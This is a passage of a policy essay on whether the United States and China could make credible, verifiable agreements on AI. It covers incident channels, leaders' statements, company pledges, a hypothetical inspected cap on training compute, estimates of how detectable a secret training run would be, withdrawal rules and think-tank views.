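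Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to tell each other. If they did both, the channel would be a mild check on each government, which would have to disclose its companies' failures. But each would still decide for itself what to disclose, and a government hiding a forbidden project would not report an accident in it. The channel would also fail if one side refused to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023, when his American counterpart called after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

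### Speeches, frameworks and company pledges

Xi gave his fullest public account of AI risk on 17 July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai. MIRI quotes him as calling for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control", and for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. Because Xi said this himself, Chinese officials have permission to take the risk seriously. But the definite pledges were about aid rather than restraint. China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026) reports that China would offer 5,000 training places over five years to help developing countries build up their own AI. Xi also objected to "overstretching" national security (Fortune, 2026), a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls.

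The safety framework that the Cyberspace Administration updated in September warns that AI could make cyberattacks more sophisticated and easier to carry out on a large scale. It also stresses the need to watch for progress that outruns human control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The first two versions, in 2024 and 2025, were guidance for developers and carried no penalties. Such a document can change how Chinese laboratories test their systems, but Beijing can revise it at any time without breaking a promise.

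Some Chinese companies have made pledges that come closer to restraint. In May 2024 the Beijing company Zhipu AI joined fifteen others from around the world in promising to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. That December seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments from a Chinese industry alliance, on matters such as model testing and data protection. But each company that signed the first pledge sets its own limits, so it can keep its promise by choosing loose ones. The Chinese government made no promises in either document, and Zhipu's pledge would not stop the government from ordering it to build a dangerous system.

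Beijing has so far rejected a general slowdown. In September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Asked about such calls, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering", and the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and tighten its controls on technology exports to China. According to Mint, Chinese AI executives have generally not asked for a slowdown, unlike some American ones.

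### What Washington has promised

The American position is no firmer. Trump responded to the same calls by dismissing the danger as a "hoax" and, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), as part of a conspiracy to help China win. So in September Beijing and Trump each treated a slowdown as a scheme that would benefit the other side. Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, whereas China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing it. That leaves bilateral agreements as the only kind both might accept.

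After Shenzhen, Trump sounded more willing to accept limits on AI. Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He added that whoever wins the AI race wins. Bessent argued that human control of weapons has nothing to do with that race, so the two countries can agree on it while they compete. That may be right for a rule about who gives the order to fire, but a limit on AI training would limit the race itself, and neither government has offered one.

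### A harder promise, and who would have to agree to it

Suppose the two governments went much further, and each promised that nobody in its territory, or working for it abroad, would train an AI system using more than 10²⁷ operations without first telling the other side and admitting its inspectors. An operation is a single calculation, and the threshold is only an example. Unlike the existing understandings, this promise would let each government inspect its rival's work on the technology in which both most want to lead.

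In China, Xi would decide with whichever colleagues he chose to consult, and the NPC Standing Committee would then ratify the decision. The armed forces would probably be the main obstacle, but Xi commands them. He could sign the agreement, change the secrecy laws and instruct every large company within a few months.

An American president could sign an agreement as quickly as a Chinese leader but could carry out much less of it alone. In October 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry, to order companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump cancelled the order on the day he returned to office. A president might use that law to require such reports again, but letting Chinese inspectors into private data centres would almost certainly need an act of Congress. A 1961 law also forbids the government to accept militarily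 significant limits on American "armaments" except by treaty or with the approval of Congress, and lawyers would dispute whether an AI system is an armament.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how the United States might approve and carry out an AI treaty. The Senate approved the convention in 1997, and Congress passed a law to carry it out the following year. Under that law, a company can refuse to admit international inspectors until the government obtains a warrant, and the president can turn down an inspection he thinks would threaten national security. Congress might well write similar exceptions into a law on AI, and Beijing would ask for exceptions of its own.

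American consent is harder to get than Chinese consent, but it is stronger evidence that the country intends to comply, because part of the opposition would have voted for it. Signing would be weaker evidence in both countries if secretly getting ahead brought a large advantage. Leaders who intended to keep the agreement would worry more about being cheated and hesitate to sign, while leaders who intended to cheat would be even more eager for their rival to hold back.

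### Who would see a breach

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that nobody could tell an honest AI programme from a dishonest one because AI has nothing like a warship's tonnage for inspectors to measure. That is true of many things a laboratory does, but very large training runs need equipment that is hard to conceal.

According to Bessent, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy. Its peak speed in training is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which developers might achieve 40 per cent. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 29 million chip-days, which is nearly ten months with 100,000 chips or a little over three with 300,000. The 100,000 chips would need about 140 megawatts of electricity, and the 300,000 would need about 420, roughly the output of a medium-sized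 gas power station.

The length of the run matters because inspectors who find it early can stop it before the state benefits. In the earlier examples, a state kept its gain of 10 even if others caught it. Suppose instead that if the run is discovered, it ends and the state loses 12, so the state gains only by finishing in secret. Suppose also that inspectors and spies together have a 20 per cent chance of finding the run each month. The table shows what the state can expect from cheating if a secret lead is worth 10 and if it is worth 40.

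| Size and length of the run | Chance of discovery before it ends | Expected result if the lead is worth 10 | Expected result if the lead is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for ten months | 89% | −9.6 | −6.4 |
| 300,000 chips for three months | 49% | −0.7 | +14.6 |

With the smaller site, cheating is not worthwhile even when the lead is worth 40. With the larger one, it falls just short of being worthwhile at 10 and is clearly worthwhile at 40. A larger site would also be easier to notice, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, inspectors could not rely on the run taking long, and they would need to know where the chips are before it begins. The American export controls of 16 November might help a little, because they aim to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries, where they could hide a run from inspectors in China.

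R Street's objection is stronger against the threshold itself. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, two years after the agreement a developer could match a run of 10²⁷ operations with one of about 1.1 × 10²⁶, without having to give notice. The two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, with new agreement at home and abroad each time.

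American openness would help inspectors find a company's secret training run, but not one in a military laboratory. To find that, Beijing would depend on its spies and inspectors, much as Washington would in China. The more valuable a secret lead looked, the more likely each government would be to move the work into such a laboratory.

### Who could punish a breach

If China broke the promise, the punishment would have to come from abroad, because Chinese officials, scientists and companies could warn their leaders but not penalise them. Washington has already imposed the most obvious penalty by restricting sales of advanced chips. It could also block sales of the H200, but Bessent says China has ordered few of them while it tries to build its own chips. The remaining American threat is to resume large training runs without telling Beijing, which would frighten Beijing only if it believed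 the United States had really been holding back.

If Washington broke the promise, Beijing could do the same, and it could also restrict exports of rare earths, on which American industry depends. Washington might also face a penalty at home from people who fear the technology. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. A politician with those views would object to a secret American training run even without a promise to Beijing.

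It is unclear how many American voters agree with Ansari, and those who do may belong mostly to one party. A president from the other party could lose little by ignoring them. The bigger the lead from a secret run, the less any later penalty would matter, at home or abroad. To deter a secret run, the other side would have to respond while it was under way, before the evidence was conclusive.

### How it could end, and what a new leader could do

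Arms treaties usually let a state leave if events threaten its highest interests, with notice of commonly three or six months. An American president could give that notice on his own, and the Chinese leadership could do so after a vote of the NPC Standing Committee. If Congress had written the agreed limit into law, American companies would still have to obey it after the president left the agreement, but he might not enforce it. In 2025 Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American market.

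A government that expected a decisive gain from a secret training run would have no reason to give six months' notice of withdrawal, because the other side could use the time to prepare its own run. It would train the system first and withdraw later, if at all.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi may well stay in office until 2032 or later. An American president from another party might leave the agreement within weeks, while China would be more likely to keep the same policy until Xi died or changed his mind. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. He meant this as reassurance, but it would worry people planning for 2030, when Trump will be out of office.

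A new leader also inherits his predecessor's secrets and may choose to reveal them. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet Union had kept developing biological weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. An incoming American president might also want to expose a rival party's breach, unless the secret system was useful enough that he preferred to keep it. A new Chinese leader would have less reason to reveal a breach, since he would come from the same party and would be accusing the people who had promoted him.

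### Whether to seek a deal at all

R Street argued before the May summit that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing that limits American AI. It cites two cases in which, in its view, states that kept to an arms treaty lost ground to one that did not. Japan left the Washington naval treaties in the 1930s and built the warships it wanted, after the other powers had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in the world.

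The second case supports this less well than it seems to. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing the treaty. The convention also had no inspections, so its failure doesn't show that inspections fail, and is a reason to insist on them. Japan gave the two years' notice that the naval treaty required, which other countries could have used to build warships. R Street's advice is sounder as a warning against AI limits that nobody could check than as guidance on limits that both sides could check, because it assumes the second kind is impossible. It also leaves out the downsides of the race that would continue without a deal.

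Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also wants talks, but more ambitious ones. He would have the two governments compare how they test AI for extreme risks, without sharing details that could help someone cause harm. He thinks this has a better chance than it did in 2024 because Chinese researchers now run such tests themselves. One of Anthropic's founders has said that the Shanghai AI Lab's findings resembled Anthropic's. Such talks need little trust, since each side can use what it learns whether or not the other keeps any promise.

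Singer firmly rejects trading chips for safety, in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese commitments. Such a trade could make China's promises either more or less credible. Delivering chips in yearly instalments would give Washington something to withhold after a breach, which it now mostly lacks. But each instalment would also make a secret training run easier, and China could break its promise once it had enough chips. Singer also calls a grand bargain to calm the whole competition unrealistic and undesirable. The agreement on training runs falls somewhere between that bargain and the talks he recommends.

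MIRI is the most hopeful about China. Its researchers wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence that depends on both countries, and in July 2026 it published its collection of Chinese statements. The collection includes a 2025 warning from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang that reckless competition would lead to a danger everyone could see coming, and a 2023 call from China's ambassador to the United Nations for people to be able to "press the stop button". Senior people made these statements over several years, so it is hard to argue that Beijing has never considered the danger. But officials gave up nothing by making them, and most of the statements call for international rules without naming any limit that China would accept. The collection also appeared two months before Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown, so it does not take that reply into account.

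Chinese scholars have their own doubts about the United States. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the two countries must not let domestic politics hold their relations hostage, and he worried that anti-China feeling might return in Washington. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks summits are worth having only if they create arrangements that can work without the presidents intervening each time. Their concern is reasonable, given that American presidents have left their predecessors' agreements with Iran and on the climate. The Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions three days before Trump met Xi, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day.

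These restrictions are also the main reason Beijing might see a limit on training as a trap. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, observes that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit that froze both countries in place would preserve the American lead, and if the agreement collapsed, American chip controls would still slow China's efforts to catch up. McGuire suspects that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two governments can achieve.
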